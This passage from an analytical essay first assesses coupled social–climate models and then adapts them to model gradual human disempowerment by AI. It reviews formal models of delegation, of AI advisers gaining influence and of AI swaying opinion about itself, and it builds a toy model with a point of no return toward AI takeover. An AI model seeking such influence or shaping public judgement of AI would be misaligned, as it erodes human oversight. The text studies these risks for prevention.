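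Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. The price rose by about the same percentage in the latest year, so there is no sign yet of acceleration. At that rate, the average price would reach only about $54 by 2040.

The average also makes carbon pricing look stronger than it is, because carbon prices cover just over 29% of emissions. Governments collected $107 billion from carbon pricing in 2025, less than $2 for each of the 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases emitted that year. The emissions total appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's copy of a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

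The World Bank found that the most significant recent developments in carbon pricing were in India and Viet Nam. Canada, one of the nine rich countries in the model's data, ended its federal fuel charge in April 2025. This was the main reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20%, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. In the model, rich countries lead and others follow, so it can't represent middle-income countries introducing carbon prices while a rich one withdraws one.

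The United States has reversed policies too, mostly subsidies and regulations rather than carbon prices. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that these reversals happened quickly, although more than half of Americans still call climate change a very or moderately big problem.

The model by Moore and colleagues is unlikely to produce such a reversal. They counted people who see a major threat as supporters of climate policy, people who see a minor threat as neutral and everyone else as opponents. By that rule, Pew's 2025 figures of 67%, 24% and 9% give supporters a lead of 58 points, which should push the carbon price up. The model's status quo bias is also symmetric, so repealing climate policy takes as large a majority against it as passing it takes in favour. Real governments can repeal a policy without that majority, because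 people also vote on many other issues. The election model by Di Benedetto and colleagues can reproduce this, since its voters may remove a green government over unemployment.

One defence is that the model represents an average of nine countries, which can keep rising even if one of them repeals its tax. That is a fair defence if the aim is to project global emissions, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a particular policy will last. Australia, also among the nine, repealed its carbon pricing law in 2014, within the period used for fitting, and the group's data include the repeal only as part of the average.

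### What a few years can rule out

The events since 2020 count most against the runs in which support spread rapidly, policy tightened sharply during the 2020s and emissions reached zero by 2060. These made up 28.2% of all runs and ended with average warming of 1.8 °C. Suppose the recent fall in concern is a third as likely in those runs as in the others. Their share should then drop to

(28.2 ÷ 3) ÷ (28.2 ÷ 3 + 71.8) = 0.116, or about 12%.

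The chance of staying below 2 °C would also drop, because it comes largely from the same runs. The factor of one third is only an illustration, but refitting the model with the 2022 and 2025 surveys would give an estimate.

The same events do little to distinguish between the remaining runs. In 18% of all runs, opinion and policy develop much as on the modal path, but clean technology stays expensive and the world warms by 3.0 °C. Today's surveys and carbon prices would look alike in both futures. In other runs, strict policy arrives only after 2040 or even after 2080, and a few years of slow progress would fit those runs too.

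Three years of falling concern refute the idea that support can only rise, but that is too short a period to show that the decline will continue. A recovery by 2030 would still fit the modal path.

### Dated baselines

UNEP's latest annual report, published in October 2026, estimates that current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, or 2.6 °C if countries also kept their pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Both estimates are far below the baselines of 4.9 °C in the Climate Social Model and 3.9 °C in the model by Moore and colleagues.

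UNEP's number is uncertain. *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal 'in the next few years'* (Borenstein, 2026) reports 2.6 °C under current policies, from another UN report a month earlier. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also estimated 2.8 °C, down from 3.1 °C the year before, but about 0.1 °C of the improvement in that year's projections came from changes in method.

Even so, replacing the old baselines changes how the results look:

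| Result | Warming by 2100 | Compared with the study's own baseline | Compared with 2.8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Social Model, coolest run | 3.4 °C | 1.5 °C cooler | 0.6 °C warmer |
| Climate Social Model, hottest run | 6.2 °C | 1.3 °C warmer | 3.4 °C warmer |
| Moore and colleagues, coolest cluster | 1.8 °C | 2.1 °C cooler | 1.0 °C cooler |
| Moore and colleagues, modal path | 2.3 °C | 1.6 °C cooler | 0.5 °C cooler |
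| Moore and colleagues, hottest cluster | 3.6 °C | 0.3 °C cooler | 0.8 °C warmer |

The comparison is rough, because the studies use different climate models and UNEP usually quotes a temperature that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, which is higher than a central estimate. But the differences are too large to come from these two factors alone. The hottest cluster looks like a world where society helped a little when compared with its own baseline, but like one that abandoned much of what governments had already done when compared with current policies.

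Moore and colleagues knew that their baseline was higher than the path under current policies. They wanted a baseline without any climate policy because the model calculates policy itself, and they rejected an even hotter scenario because it was a worst case. Their baseline is therefore reasonable for measuring the effect of all climate policy, including policies from before 2020, but poor for measuring what a future change in opinion could add. Of the 1.6 °C between the baseline and the modal path, 1.1 °C is the difference between no policy and the policies that UNEP counts as already in place.

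Some of that 1.1 °C may not come from policy. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. If energy demand turns out lower than in the baseline, a comparison with that baseline counts the difference as part of society's response to climate change.

A high baseline also increases the modelled effect of each person who starts mitigating. In the imitation models, emissions equal the baseline multiplied by the share of people who don't mitigate. If the baseline averages 60 billion tonnes of CO2 a year for 75 years and a quarter of the population starts mitigating, they avoid 1,125 billion tonnes, or about 0.5 °C of warming at the IPCC's central estimate. With a baseline of 40 billion tonnes, the same change in behaviour avoids about 0.34 °C.

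Newer baselines can instead be too low. *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (Katz-Rosene, 2026) points out that CO2 emissions are now above those in all the main scenarios for the current round of climate modelling, including the one named "High". It would help if modellers ran each social model with several baselines and reported how much the social effect changed.

### The case for putting society inside the model

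Any baseline includes an assumption about society. UNEP's estimate for current policies assumes that governments neither strengthen nor repeal them, in a decade when they have done both. Those who want society inside the model see this unacknowledged social forecast as the central problem with fixed scenarios.

Scenarios for meeting a target have the same problem. UNEP's 2025 report used a path to 1.5 °C that assumed emissions cuts from 2020, which didn't happen. Its 2026 report uses new paths that assume stringent cuts from 2025, but total CO2 emissions were on course for a record when it came out that October. The new paths also have to pass feasibility tests, which depend on someone's judgment of what a society can do.

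These assumptions affect who has to act. At *Advancing Justice and Social Science Integration in Climate Modeling*, a 2026 session at the European geoscience conference EGU, Shonali Pachauri argued that standard models assign large emissions cuts to regions with high technical potential but weak institutions and little finance. A model with no equation for politics can produce that result by choosing the cheapest places to cut.

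In their 2020 essay, Beckage and colleagues argue that leaving human responses out of climate models makes projections less realistic and some questions impossible to answer, such as whether food shortages or migration would change climate policy, or whether people would feel less need to cut emissions if governments cooled the planet artificially. Modellers who fix the emissions path in advance have to assume the answers to these questions.

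They accept that adding society to climate models may make projections more uncertain at first. They see this as a benefit because it reveals uncertainty that already existed and shows researchers which data to collect first. They also think that linking social and climate models may bring larger benefits than further refining the physics alone.

Peng and colleagues made a more practical argument in 2021. Someone choosing between policies needs to know which would stay in place, because a policy that looks best in a model achieves nothing if the government has to drop it, as the French fuel tax showed.

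### The case for keeping it outside

Supporters of fixed scenarios can reply that a scenario only describes how the climate will respond if emissions follow a given path. It isn't wrong if emissions follow a different one. UNEP calculates that emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 for the lowest path that returns to 1.5 °C, while countries' new pledges would cut them by 11–15%. Governments can use this comparison to see how far short they are, and it would be just as useful if they ignored it.

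On this view, predicting policy defeats the purpose of a model meant to inform it. Suppose a minister wants advice on a carbon tax and consults a model that calculates the tax from public opinion. The minister's decision is already one of the model's results, which leaves nothing to advise on. The projection could also be self-fulfilling. If it shows that voters will reject the tax, the minister may never propose it, and nobody will find out whether voters would have rejected it.

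The economist Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that integrated assessment models were close to useless for evaluating policy. Modellers had more or less arbitrarily chosen some of the most important inputs, such as how much weight to give future generations, and the equations for damage from high warming had almost no basis in theory or data. The models still produced exact figures, which gave a false impression of knowledge.

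Pindyck's criticism was about the economics of climate damage, but it applies at least as strongly to opinion. Bury and colleagues called their own social parameters speculative. Moore and colleagues report the share of runs on the modal path as 48.4%, to a tenth of a percentage point, although they drew eleven parameters from ranges they had chosen themselves.

*Improving Climate Change Mitigation Analysis*, a summary of a 2020 paper, takes a position between the two sides. It divides the effect of a measure into three parts: the emissions it would save if everyone who could take part did, the share of those people who would take part, and how politically feasible it is to introduce. Researchers can often estimate the share from data, but they have no reliable methods for estimating political feasibility.

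A measure's expected saving depends heavily on its chance of being introduced. If a measure could save 100 million tonnes if everyone took part, and 30% of people would, it would save 30 million tonnes once in force. With a 50% chance of being introduced, its expected saving is 15 million tonnes. If that chance could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the expected saving could be anywhere from 3 to 27 million tonnes. The researchers suggest asking experts to estimate the chance at first, and then finding ways for models to calculate it, because political feasibility depends so much on circumstances.

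Manjana Milkoreit, in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023), warned that researchers were using the term "social tipping point" too loosely and too often. The term normally implies that feedbacks carry a society past a threshold into a new state that is hard to reverse, so a rapid and welcome change isn't enough. In Pew's figures, concern rose from 55% to 76% between 2013 and 2020, which might have looked like a society tipping toward climate action, but the later fall suggests that the change was easier to reverse than the term implies.

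### How each side can answer

Those who favour coupled models can reasonably say that the models advise many people who don't set climate policy, including engineers who design sea walls and companies that build power stations. Even a minister has more control over a policy's design than over whether it lasts. Di Benedetto and colleagues found that when governments change, a package with a ban on new fossil plants does better than a carbon tax alone. A minister could use that finding, and a model with fixed policy couldn't have produced it.

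Supporters of coupled models have a weaker answer to Pindyck. They can reply that a modeller who fixes policy in effect assumes that the public won't respond, which is also a guess, and probably a bad one over 75 years. But readers can easily see and discount that assumption, while it is much harder for them to see how a 48.4% share depends on the ranges of eleven parameters. Pindyck's criticism therefore applies most strongly to probabilities, and much less to a coupled model that only shows how a backlash could develop.

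Coupled models can encourage loose use of the term "tipping point" or help to correct it. Moore and colleagues demonstrated cascades in their model, but found that these became uncommon once they fitted it to data. A verbal argument about tipping could not have revealed how uncommon they were.

### Forecasting, exploring and comparing

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things from a model. Take a carbon tax that starts at $50 per tonne:

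| Purpose | Question | Treatment of policy | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | How high will the tax be in 2040? | The model calculates it | Later events, if it does worse than a simple trend |
| Exploring mechanisms | How could the tax lose public support? | The model calculates it, under many assumptions | The mechanism disappears under other reasonable assumptions |
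| Comparing policies | Would returning the revenue save jobs? | The researcher sets it | The economy responds differently where governments try it |

Fixed paths are often better for comparing policies. Lackner and colleagues could compare 133 tax paths only because opinion couldn't change any of them. The largest uncertainty may also come from value judgements rather than behaviour. At the same geoscience conference, Palok Biswas and colleagues presented a model that compares climate policies under different ideas of fairness. The choice between these ideas explained more than half of the variation in the model's recommended emissions cuts by 2050. A forecast of public opinion can't settle value judgements such as how much weight a government should give to the poor.

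A model used to explore mechanisms has to include society, but its parameters don't need to be exact as long as nobody reads the results as probabilities. Most of the studies so far are best used this way.

The underlying disagreement is about forecasting. Beckage and colleagues want coupled models to develop into tools for "robust projections", and Moore wants probabilities that planners can use. Critics doubt that anyone can forecast climate policy well enough for that. The record since 2020 supports the critics so far, because the projection did best on total emissions, which were also the easiest part to get right. The fall in concern and the repeals were harder to foresee, and the model handles them badly.

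Modellers could test this properly by publishing forecasts of opinion, carbon prices and emissions for each of the nine countries before the next surveys come out. They should also publish a simple extrapolation of past trends for comparison. If the coupled model's forecasts aren't more accurate than the extrapolation over five years, there is little reason to trust its probabilities for 2100.

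## Carrying the design over to AI-driven disempowerment

Researchers can check the simulated public in a social–climate model against surveys and carbon prices. They have no comparable record of a society losing influence to AI, so for now models of that process can only explore how it might happen. Modellers can start from the detailed verbal theory in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), where Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state have served people partly because they depended on people, and that AI could end this dependence.

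### Why institutions might stop serving people

People influence large institutions explicitly, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions need them. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content even when no election is due. Culture has had a similar constraint, because a way of life that left its followers unable to work or raise children tended to disappear.

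If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, people lose their implicit influence first. They may still vote and own shares, but fewer decisions depend on their cooperation. This happens even without a hostile AI or a sudden takeover if firms and governments that rely on AI outcompete those that rely on people.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, when people lose influence in one area, their influence in the others weakens too. Companies that earn their money from AI have the means and the motive to resist regulation. A government that taxes those companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to workers. AI-produced culture could make these changes seem normal or even desirable.

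The links between the three areas also affect which solutions would work. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit says that experts tend to rely on one area to fix problems in another. They expect the state to redistribute if people lose their wages, democratic culture to hold the state to account if it stops serving them, and the economy or the state to correct culture if it drifts. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but they can't all be right if all three areas weaken for the same reason.

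Writers on this subject often compare a future state that depends on AI with one that depends on oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments with large oil revenues lose the incentive to look after their people, and that governments living on AI taxes would too. It concludes that governments must pass such taxes while they still have that incentive. The comparison is weaker than it looks. The paper describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points to Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway's example suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, police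 and army, and a government with AI might not need people for this work.

### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism is an online post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It accepts that wages may vanish but points out that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn something, governments can tax it at more than 50%. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality with a small group of owners and officials in control, not a world that nobody controls.

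The post also asks how the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems were well aligned, meaning they did what these leaders wanted. The leaders would have truthful advisers to warn them and strong reasons to cooperate. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

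In the comments, a co-author replied that property and taxation both depend on the state, so this answer relies more heavily on an institution that has less and less reason to care about citizens. Those who hold formal power may also lose real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, and James II was deposed.

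If people who lose influence usually fight for it, a model of gradual decline needs an equation for their resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that in the scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, every feedback reinforces the danger, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and provoke countermovements, which could slow the process, reverse it or send countries down different paths.

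Jedlička is right that the scenarios can't show that disempowerment would result if they leave out the balancing feedbacks. But identifying mobilisation as one of those feedbacks doesn't show that it would be strong enough to prevent disempowerment. The climate models had the same problem, because they included feedback loops that were plausible but whose strength hadn't been measured.

Other critics trust existing rights to protect people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would probably agree that these formal rights will survive for a while, but they doubt that using them would still change much.

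The critical post also suggests that society can deal with the problems as they emerge, since the process is gradual and people will understand it better later. This holds if people's concern rises faster than their influence falls, and a coupled model is a good way to work out what that would require.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes low human influence at a given moment from permanent loss of influence, which requires that people have no realistic way to restore it. Heavy dependence on AI is not enough to make the loss permanent. To show permanent disempowerment, a model therefore has to include the ways people might recover influence as well as how much they have at each moment.

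### Formal models so far

Since early 2025, several papers have turned parts of the argument into equations. Some of them assume the decline of human influence rather than deriving it. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) assumes that wages fall exponentially as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) takes a larger share of labour. It then derives human economic power from wages, so its finding that this power collapses when AGI does all the work follows necessarily from the assumption about wages.

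Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, goes further by letting two quantities affect each other. One is the capacity of human institutions to question and change what AGI systems recommend. The other is delegation, the share of decisions that institutions leave to those systems:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × delegation − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

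When institutions delegate fully and don't use their own capacity, it shrinks by 17% a year and halves in less than four years. As capacity falls, institutions delegate more. In the simulations, they reach a point of no return after about 18 years. Standard safeguards, such as formal channels for contesting decisions, delay this to 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term planning delay it to 38 years.

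Sahoo describes two stable outcomes, one of which preserves human control. But the part in brackets can never exceed 1, so capacity in this equation can never grow. Institutions can rebuild expertise by hiring and training people, and a model needs a term for that before it can be used to test whether the loss is irreversible. The rates are also doubtful. Sahoo took them from research on outsourcing, privatisation and forgotten skills, and some of that research gives losses per month. A loss of 10% a month compounds to about 72% a year, so it hardly supports an annual rate of 8%.

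Other models describe people rather than institutions. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) has three linked equations, for human cognitive capacity, the quality of the data people produce, and the capability of AI models trained on that data. People's capacity grows with the thinking they still do themselves and decays with the thinking they hand over. If we set the rates of growth and decay to 1 and leave out education and other outside help, capacity settles at 4 when people hand over 20% of their thinking and at 0.25 when they hand over 80%. The equation for human capacity includes neither data quality nor AI capability, so AI capability affects human capacity only if better AI leads people to hand over more of their thinking.

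*The enrichment paradox* (2026) also models human capability under delegation. It finds a tipping boundary near which two populations with the same settings can end up in different states because one started with more skill. The paper compares averaged equations with a simulation of individuals. The averaged equations overstated the loss of capability because, in the simulation, some people kept their skills while others lost them. Most formal work on disempowerment uses averages, so it may overstate the loss too.

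In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a person follows an AI adviser with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Following the advice raises that probability and disuse lowers it, so an adviser can use its current influence to gain more later. The model leaves out a third common response, which is to use the advice to make a better plan of one's own. For example, a driver might hear a suggested detour, infer that there is traffic ahead and choose their own way around it. Including this response would make reliance on AI look less like lost control.

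*Polarization by Design* (2025) shifts the focus from individuals to the electorate. A ruling elite needs a majority for its policy and can pay to shift public opinion. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, public preferences constrain the elite less because it can increasingly choose them. The paper predicts that opinion will move faster toward an even split, because an elite that is unsure what it will want later benefits if it can tip the public either way at low cost. In this model a human elite gains the power, as the critics of gradual disempowerment expect.

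The most promising measure of influence comes from RAND, an American research institute. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) defines decisive coalitions as groups large enough to settle a decision. It tracks how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are and who belongs to them.

In a five-member committee that decides by majority, for example, any three members can settle a vote. If AI systems take two of the seats, the three remaining people can still win on their own, and the AI systems can't win without at least one of them. If AI systems take just one more seat, control passes to them, because they can then win on their own and the two remaining people can't.

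Moon and Boudreaux distinguish this kind of change, in which AI gains decision-making power, from two others. In one, fewer people take part. In the other, AI systems choose which options reach the people who decide, while every human keeps their seat on the committee. Their model gives modellers something to measure, but it doesn't calculate how fast any of these changes would happen or whether the public would resist.

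### An economic model to attach opinion to

Climate researchers attached their opinion modules to existing models of the climate or the economy. The nearest equivalent for AI is GATE, an integrated assessment model of automation by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI (2025), in *GATE*, describes three modules:

1. The AI development module turns spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the software.
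2. The automation module turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them.
3. The macroeconomic module combines people, AI and other capital to calculate output, consumption and investment.

Some of the output is reinvested in AI, which automates more tasks and raises output again. This is a reinforcing feedback, though slow construction, energy limits and tasks that AI can't yet do limit it. Users can change the assumptions in an online version and compare the resulting paths.

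The model includes two extreme scenarios for workers who lose their tasks. Either they all move smoothly to tasks that AI can't do, or they leave the labour force for good. Epoch AI chose these extremes to keep the analysis clear, and most real cases would fall in between.

The model's user sets policy, for example by adding a tax or changing how much of the benefit of research investors take into account. The model has no voters, parties or lobbies. A single benevolent planner decides how much to save and invest to maximize one representative household's consumption over time. DICE treats the world's climate policy in much the same way.

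An opinion module could take the share of automated tasks and the number of displaced workers from GATE each year, and return a tax on AI investment or a limit on which tasks firms may automate. One obstacle is that GATE's representative household receives the average gain from automation, so nobody in it is poorer because of AI. Modellers would have to split it into at least owners and workers, as Lackner and colleagues split the single household in DSK.

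The planner also chooses the whole path in advance. If voters could change the rules each year, the modellers would have to either recalculate the path after every change or let the planner foresee how voters would react.

A more basic problem is that the planner always acts for the household. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether the economy will go on serving people once it no longer depends on them. In GATE it does so by assumption, because the planner invests only to support people's consumption, however much work AI automates. Adding voters to the model would show how they might slow automation, but it couldn't show people losing control of the economy unless firms and governments with their own aims replaced the planner.

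### Matching the parts

With that caution, most parts of a social–climate model have a counterpart:

| Role in the model | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people react to | Global temperature | AI's share of economic activity |
| What drives it up | Emissions | Investment in AI and the handover of work and decisions |
| What the public can demand | A carbon price or a ban on fossil plants | Rules that preserve human influence |
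| Who campaigns against it | The fossil fuel industry | The AI industry |
| What delays the response | Status quo bias | Status quo bias, in institutions that may themselves rely on AI |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring AI's share of GDP. This share is a convenient interface variable, but it has no agreed definition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. It isn't obvious how to divide such a team's output between the humans and the AI.

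The rules in the third row could take several forms. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for matters such as military action and critical infrastructure. Sahoo proposes giving long-term institutions budgets that only a supermajority can change. A tax on AI would slow automation and fund redistribution, much as a carbon tax can fund dividends.

Lobbying is harder to carry over. In the model by Lackner and colleagues, a carbon tax strengthens green companies, which then lobby for climate policy. It is hard to name an industry of similar size that would profit from limits on AI. Trade unions and professions such as law and medicine might campaign for them, but they would lose members and money as automation advances. If we tied lobbying to assets, as Lackner and colleagues did, it would turn against limits once AI's share passed one half,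 and no new industry would be growing to lobby for them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The simulated public in Moore and colleagues' model can misjudge the weather, but a warmer world doesn't make anyone's judgment worse, and scientists can always compare people's beliefs with a temperature record that those beliefs don't affect. By contrast, people will increasingly learn about AI from AI, through search results, summaries, recommendations and conversation. As AI's share grows, it may have more effect on how people judge that growth. In a model, perception would then depend on the quantity that people are trying to perceive.

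A model should allow this effect to work either for or against AI companies. According to the critical post, truthful AI advisers would warn people about their own disempowerment. Such warnings would make the public more alert than it is now.

The second difference is the weight of public opinion in politics, which is fixed or nearly fixed in the climate models. Status quo bias has the same value in 2080 as in 2020, and in the election model by Di Benedetto and colleagues, votes count for as much after 3 °C of warming as before. Lackner and colleagues let lobbying power change, but lobbying works only by persuading households. A fixed weight is reasonable for the climate, since heat doesn't make governments less dependent on their citizens. But in the theory of gradual disempowerment, the decline of that weight is the main thing to explain, so a model that holds it constant assumes the theory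 is false.

The physical half of a social–climate model also rests on well-tested science, but nobody has an equally reliable equation for how AI spreads through the economy. In a coupled AI model, both halves would be uncertain, and a mistake in one would be hard to tell from a mistake in the other.

### A two-equation illustration

We can see what these differences do with a very small model. It is an illustration made for this text, its numbers are not fitted to any data, and its results are not forecasts. Let a be AI's share of economic activity and x the share of the public that supports limits on AI, both between 0 and 1. AI's share changes as follows:

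da/dt = g·a(1 − a)[1 − s(1 − a)x]

Without any support for limits, the term in square brackets equals 1 and AI follows an S-curve, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as little is left to automate. The parameter g sets the speed. Support for limits slows the spread by an amount that depends on s, the strength of the limits, and on 1 − a, the political weight of the public. This weight falls from 1 when AI does none of the work to 0 when AI does all of it.

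Growth stops when s(1 − a)x reaches 1, so the public support needed, x, is 1 ÷ [s(1 − a)]. With s = 2, this is 0.625 when AI's share, a, is 0.2, and 0.83 when it is 0.4. At a share of 0.5, the entire public must support limits, and above that no level of support is enough. In general, support can stop growth only if a is no higher than 1 − 1/s, which is 0.67 when s = 3. If s is 1 or less, limits cannot stop growth once AI has any share.

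The same level of support can therefore succeed early and fail later. If 70% of people want limits, AI's share shrinks if it starts at 0.25 but grows if it starts at 0.35. This agrees with the argument for passing taxes on AI before governments lose the incentive to pass them.

Support changes through a version of the imitation rule that Bury and colleagues used, without the norm term:

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[(r − m)a − c]

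Here κ is again the social learning rate, and c is the downside of limits on AI, such as higher prices or slower medical progress. The harm people perceive increases with AI's share at a rate r. AI's influence on opinion, m, makes the same harm look smaller. If AI makes people more alert to harm instead, m is negative.

With r = 1, c = 0.2 and an AI share of 0.5, the part in square brackets is +0.1 if m = 0.4, so support grows, and −0.1 if m = 0.8, so support shrinks. The economy is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how AI affects the public's view of it.

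More generally, support starts to grow once AI's share passes c ÷ (r − m):

| AI's influence on opinion (m) | Share at which support starts to grow | Can that still be in time, with s = 2? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.17 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.8 | Never | No |

"In time" means only that growth could still stop if everyone came to favour limits at once. Suppose m = 0.4, AI's share starts at one third, and half the public favours limits. If g = 0.2 and κ = 1 per year, AI's share reaches one half about nine years later. By then support has risen to about 61%, but stopping its growth would take 100%. Support and AI's share both keep rising until everyone in the model favours limits but nobody can impose them.

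Someone who followed only x, or only opinion polls, would see the public becoming steadily more aware of the problem. They would also need to follow the public's political weight to see that the public was losing.

### Which results come from the shape of the equations

Much of this was settled before any numbers went in. The point of no return exists because the equation multiplies support by 1 − a, which falls to zero. Nothing in the theory of gradual disempowerment requires a straight line, or a weight that ends at zero. The next table shows how much support it takes to stop AI's growth under four assumptions about political weight, all with s = 2:

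| Political weight | a = 0.2 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.6 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily to zero (1 − a) | 63% | 83% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Falls slowly, then fast (1 − a²) | 52% | 60% | 78% | Impossible |
| Falls steadily to one half (1 − a/2) | 56% | 63% | 71% | 83% |
| Never changes (1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row matches the view in *How to Count AIs* that people keep the vote and can use it. The third row might fit a country like Norway, where institutions keep working although the government needs its citizens less. In that row, a public that waits until AI's share is 0.8 can still stop it. All four curves are plausible, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether society can safely wait.

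The committee example suggests a fifth shape. Where decisions need a majority, human weight could stay almost constant and then collapse once AI systems hold half the votes. A model with a smooth curve would show some warning of this collapse, but there might be none in the real institution.

The shape also determines the long-run outcome. With m = 0.4, the two equations balance exactly when AI's share is one third and support is 75%. If political weight falls as AI grows, this balance is unstable. A small rise in AI's share weakens the public, which lets AI grow further. Support rises too, and if opinion moves fast enough, it can push AI's share back below one third. But then people relax, support fades, and AI's share rises again in a larger swing. With a weight of 1 − a, almost any starting position eventually leads to a swing that takes AI's share past the point of no return. Stronger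 limits move the point of no return but don't remove it.

If political weight is constant, AI's share swings around one third indefinitely, and the swings neither grow nor fade. If weight increases with AI's share, the swings die out and the balance holds. This is roughly what Jedlička expects from mobilisation, since people who have lost their jobs have time and a reason to organise. So how political weight changes with AI's share determines whether the model ends in takeover, endless conflict or a stable settlement, while the parameters mostly affect the timing. A modeller who chose 1 − a for its simplicity would unintentionally build takeover into the model.

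Other assumptions matter almost as much. The first equation lets strong limits reverse automation, so that AI's share falls and people stop worrying. If limits could stop AI's growth but not reverse it, AI's share would stay above one third, support would keep rising and the halt would be permanent, provided it came before the point of no return. The Climate Social Model's results similarly depended on whether changes in behaviour lasted.

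The public in this model also reacts only to AI's present share. Jedlička argues that expecting very powerful AI could disrupt society before such AI arrives, and he calls this a social singularity. If people reacted to a share 0.15 higher than the current one, support would start to grow when AI's actual share reached 0.18 instead of 0.33, well before the public had lost most of its weight. In the model by Bury and colleagues, having people look further ahead had a similarly large effect.

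A model that represents the public with one number can't show whether a falling human share means that everyone loses influence or that a few owners gain it. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with their critics on this question. A falling share of income for workers also doesn't have to mean lower wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, technology that reduced labour's share would raise wages. A model with separate equations for workers and owners could represent both outcomes, and could let owners keep their political weight while workers lose theirs.

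Political weight could also have its own equation instead of following directly from AI's share. In *Fragility and regime stability in a state–society dynamic model* (Colonescu, 2026), the power of the state and that of society develop together. The two can stay in balance within a corridor, and shocks can push a country out of it toward despotism or the collapse of the state. *Near critical interior dynamics in a model of state society interaction* (2026) represents the same balance with equations that biologists use for competing species. If AI were added to a model of this kind, people in the model could rebuild their influence by exercising it, which neither Sahoo's equation nor 1 − a allows.

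## Measurements of AI's effect on opinion, work and government

The two-equation model of disempowerment used invented numbers, some of which researchers could now replace with measurements. They have run very large experiments on how well chatbots persuade people, and pollsters have asked Americans about AI every year since 2021. Much less data exists on the public's political weight, which largely determined the model's outcome.

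### From AI to opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points in about nine minutes. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points.

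Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That is about four times the effect of an average political advertisement. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

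Both studies assigned people to conversations at random, so they show that the chatbots caused the change. Few links in the climate models have evidence this good. But a modeller needs m, AI's influence on how people judge AI's own growth, and estimating it from these results would take several steps of inference.

To measure how long AI's effect on opinion lasts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third remained in the election experiments. A single follow-up can't show whether the effect keeps fading. If it fell each month to 40% of its size the month before, an average effect of 9.4 points would shrink to 0.04 points after six months. If it stopped fading after the first month, 3.8 points would remain. Persistence could easily matter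 as much here as it did in the Climate Social Model.

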